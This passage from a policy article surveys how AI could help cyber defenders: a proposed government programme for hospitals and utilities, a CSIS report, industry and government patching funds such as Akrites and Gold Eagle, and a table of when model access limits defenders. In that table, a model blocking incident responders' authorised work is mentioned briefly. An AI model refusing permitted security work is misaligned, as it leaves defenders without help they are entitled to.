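Their main concern is what they call trailing-edge organisations, such as hospitals, ports and utilities. These organisations have survived with weak security partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and chose other targets. Cheap AI attacks remove that protection. The market may not provide the defences these organisations need, because security vendors have little reason to build products for a small and varied group of customers, and AI companies don't know how a water plant works. Funding alone won't fix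 the problem quickly either, since training skilled staff can take years.

Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want a government-backed programme to do three jobs:

- choose which defenders to help first, including makers of software and equipment that many sectors share
- turn models into tools that suit a particular workplace, and test them on simulated copies of its systems
- send engineers to install the tools and work alongside the staff

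The second job has a precedent in the work of ARPA-H, a US health research agency, which is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building a simulated hospital for testing.

The plan's weak point is timing. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months, and AISI later tested models and put the lag at four to seven months. It would be hard for a new programme to choose hospitals, build tools and train staff in that time. The programme would help hospitals prepare for later models more than it would help them use the present head start. That is still a good reason to begin, but for now defenders will have to rely more on access and ordinary precautions.

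The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets a faster schedule in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*. CSIS wants organisations to find and patch their worst flaws within the next few months, then use AI to watch continuously for attacks and new flaws. Congress would require or reward this work and pay for it where money is short, as in open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. The government would also set minimum security standards for the software it buys and apply them to new purchases six months later. A new research centre would collect data on breaches and publish the trends every quarter.

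The purchasing rule may be the most practical part, because it would push suppliers to fix products that other customers also use. The first step, patching within months, is harder because maintainers already have thousands of unfixed reports and too few people to work through them. CSIS acknowledges that the best results with AI monitoring and repair come from pilots and controlled settings, and cites a warning that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. A team that lets a model write its patches still needs someone who can review them.

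### Who pays for the repairs

In August, Anthropic launched the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The grants will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants.

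The fund gives Claude credits rather than money. Credits suit an organisation that already has engineers, because a model can help them reproduce flaws and draft fixes. Paying a volunteer to take a day off work and review the result requires money, which Anthropic's earlier $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations could provide.

OpenAI also gave money in March, when it joined Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others in funding a $12.5 million package of grants (The Linux Foundation, *Linux Foundation Announces $12.5 Million in Grant Funding*, 2026). If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for about 60 engineers for one year, to serve a very large number of projects. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have promised $5 billion for Project Lightwell, their own effort to secure open-source software (SecurityWeek).

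OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays for expert work as well as model use, which seems to help. By November, maintainers had accepted patches for about 24% of its findings, while 12% of Anthropic's reports had a patch. The two programmes cover different projects and count different things, so the comparison only hints that maintainers act sooner when a report includes a tested fix.

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June, tries to organise this help. Its founding members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several banks and telecoms companies, contribute engineers and money. According to *Linux Foundation and Industry Leaders Launch Akrites* (2026), it is meant to stop organisations from working on the same flaw separately, burying the software's maintainers in duplicate reports and sometimes shipping conflicting patches. Akrites offers a single response team and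 disclosure process. If an important program has no active maintainer, Akrites will fix the latest version itself.

The Linux Foundation says it will judge Akrites by how many systems install the patches, not by how many patches it publishes. That is the right measure, but it is hard to track because anyone can run open-source software without telling its developers.

The US government's counterpart is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. The Treasury Department runs it with help from the Pentagon and the main civilian cyber agency, and it was already operating when the White House announced it in July (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). It is meant to check reports, remove duplicates and help decide which flaws to fix first.

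Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month later had doubts about Gold Eagle. Reports go through a system at Carnegie Mellon University, and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the group there lacks the analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could then wait in another queue for weeks or months. A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract spies and criminals. Gold Eagle could be more useful near the end of the process, because the government knows which industries hostile states and criminal gangs are targeting. It can tell operators which patches to install first and what to do if they can't install them.

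### When access is still the constraint

Discovery and repair are less separate than the objection implies, because the same tools can help with both. Anthropic reported that by June many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Checking code before release avoids most of the later stages. The launch firms also fixed vulnerabilities reported by outsiders as quickly as before while publishing about twice as many vulnerabilities, so the increase in discovery did not visibly overwhelm them.

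Whether access is the main constraint depends on who owns the code, who can change it and what the team is trying to do.

| Organisation | Is access the main constraint? | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Large software maker | Often | Early use of the strongest models, for finding, fixing and pre-release checks |
| Incident responders and penetration testers | Yes, when a model blocks authorised work | Vetted access, or an open-weight model that is ready to run |
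| Small software company | Sometimes | A code-scanning product, and time set aside for fixes |
| Volunteer maintainer | Rarely | Confirmed reports with tested patches, and paid time to review them |
| Hospital or water utility | Rarely | Staff, a list of its systems, planned downtime and replacements for old equipment |

The same organisation can belong in different rows at different times. A hospital that cannot restart its servers gains little from a model that is better at finding flaws, but during a break-in it may badly need one that will read its logs, whether it uses the model directly or through a security firm.

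The PHP project needed more specialists, but it also benefited when outsiders used a restricted model to show which old bugs were dangerous. A project with hundreds of unread bug reports could use the same kind of model to sort them by danger before looking for more bugs.

For a team with its own code, the simplest way to check what it needs is to count the confirmed flaws that nobody has fixed. If the number rises every month, the team should spend its next dollar on fixing flaws and installing patches. If the number stays near zero and the team is still using an old model, a stronger model will probably find flaws that the team has time to fix.
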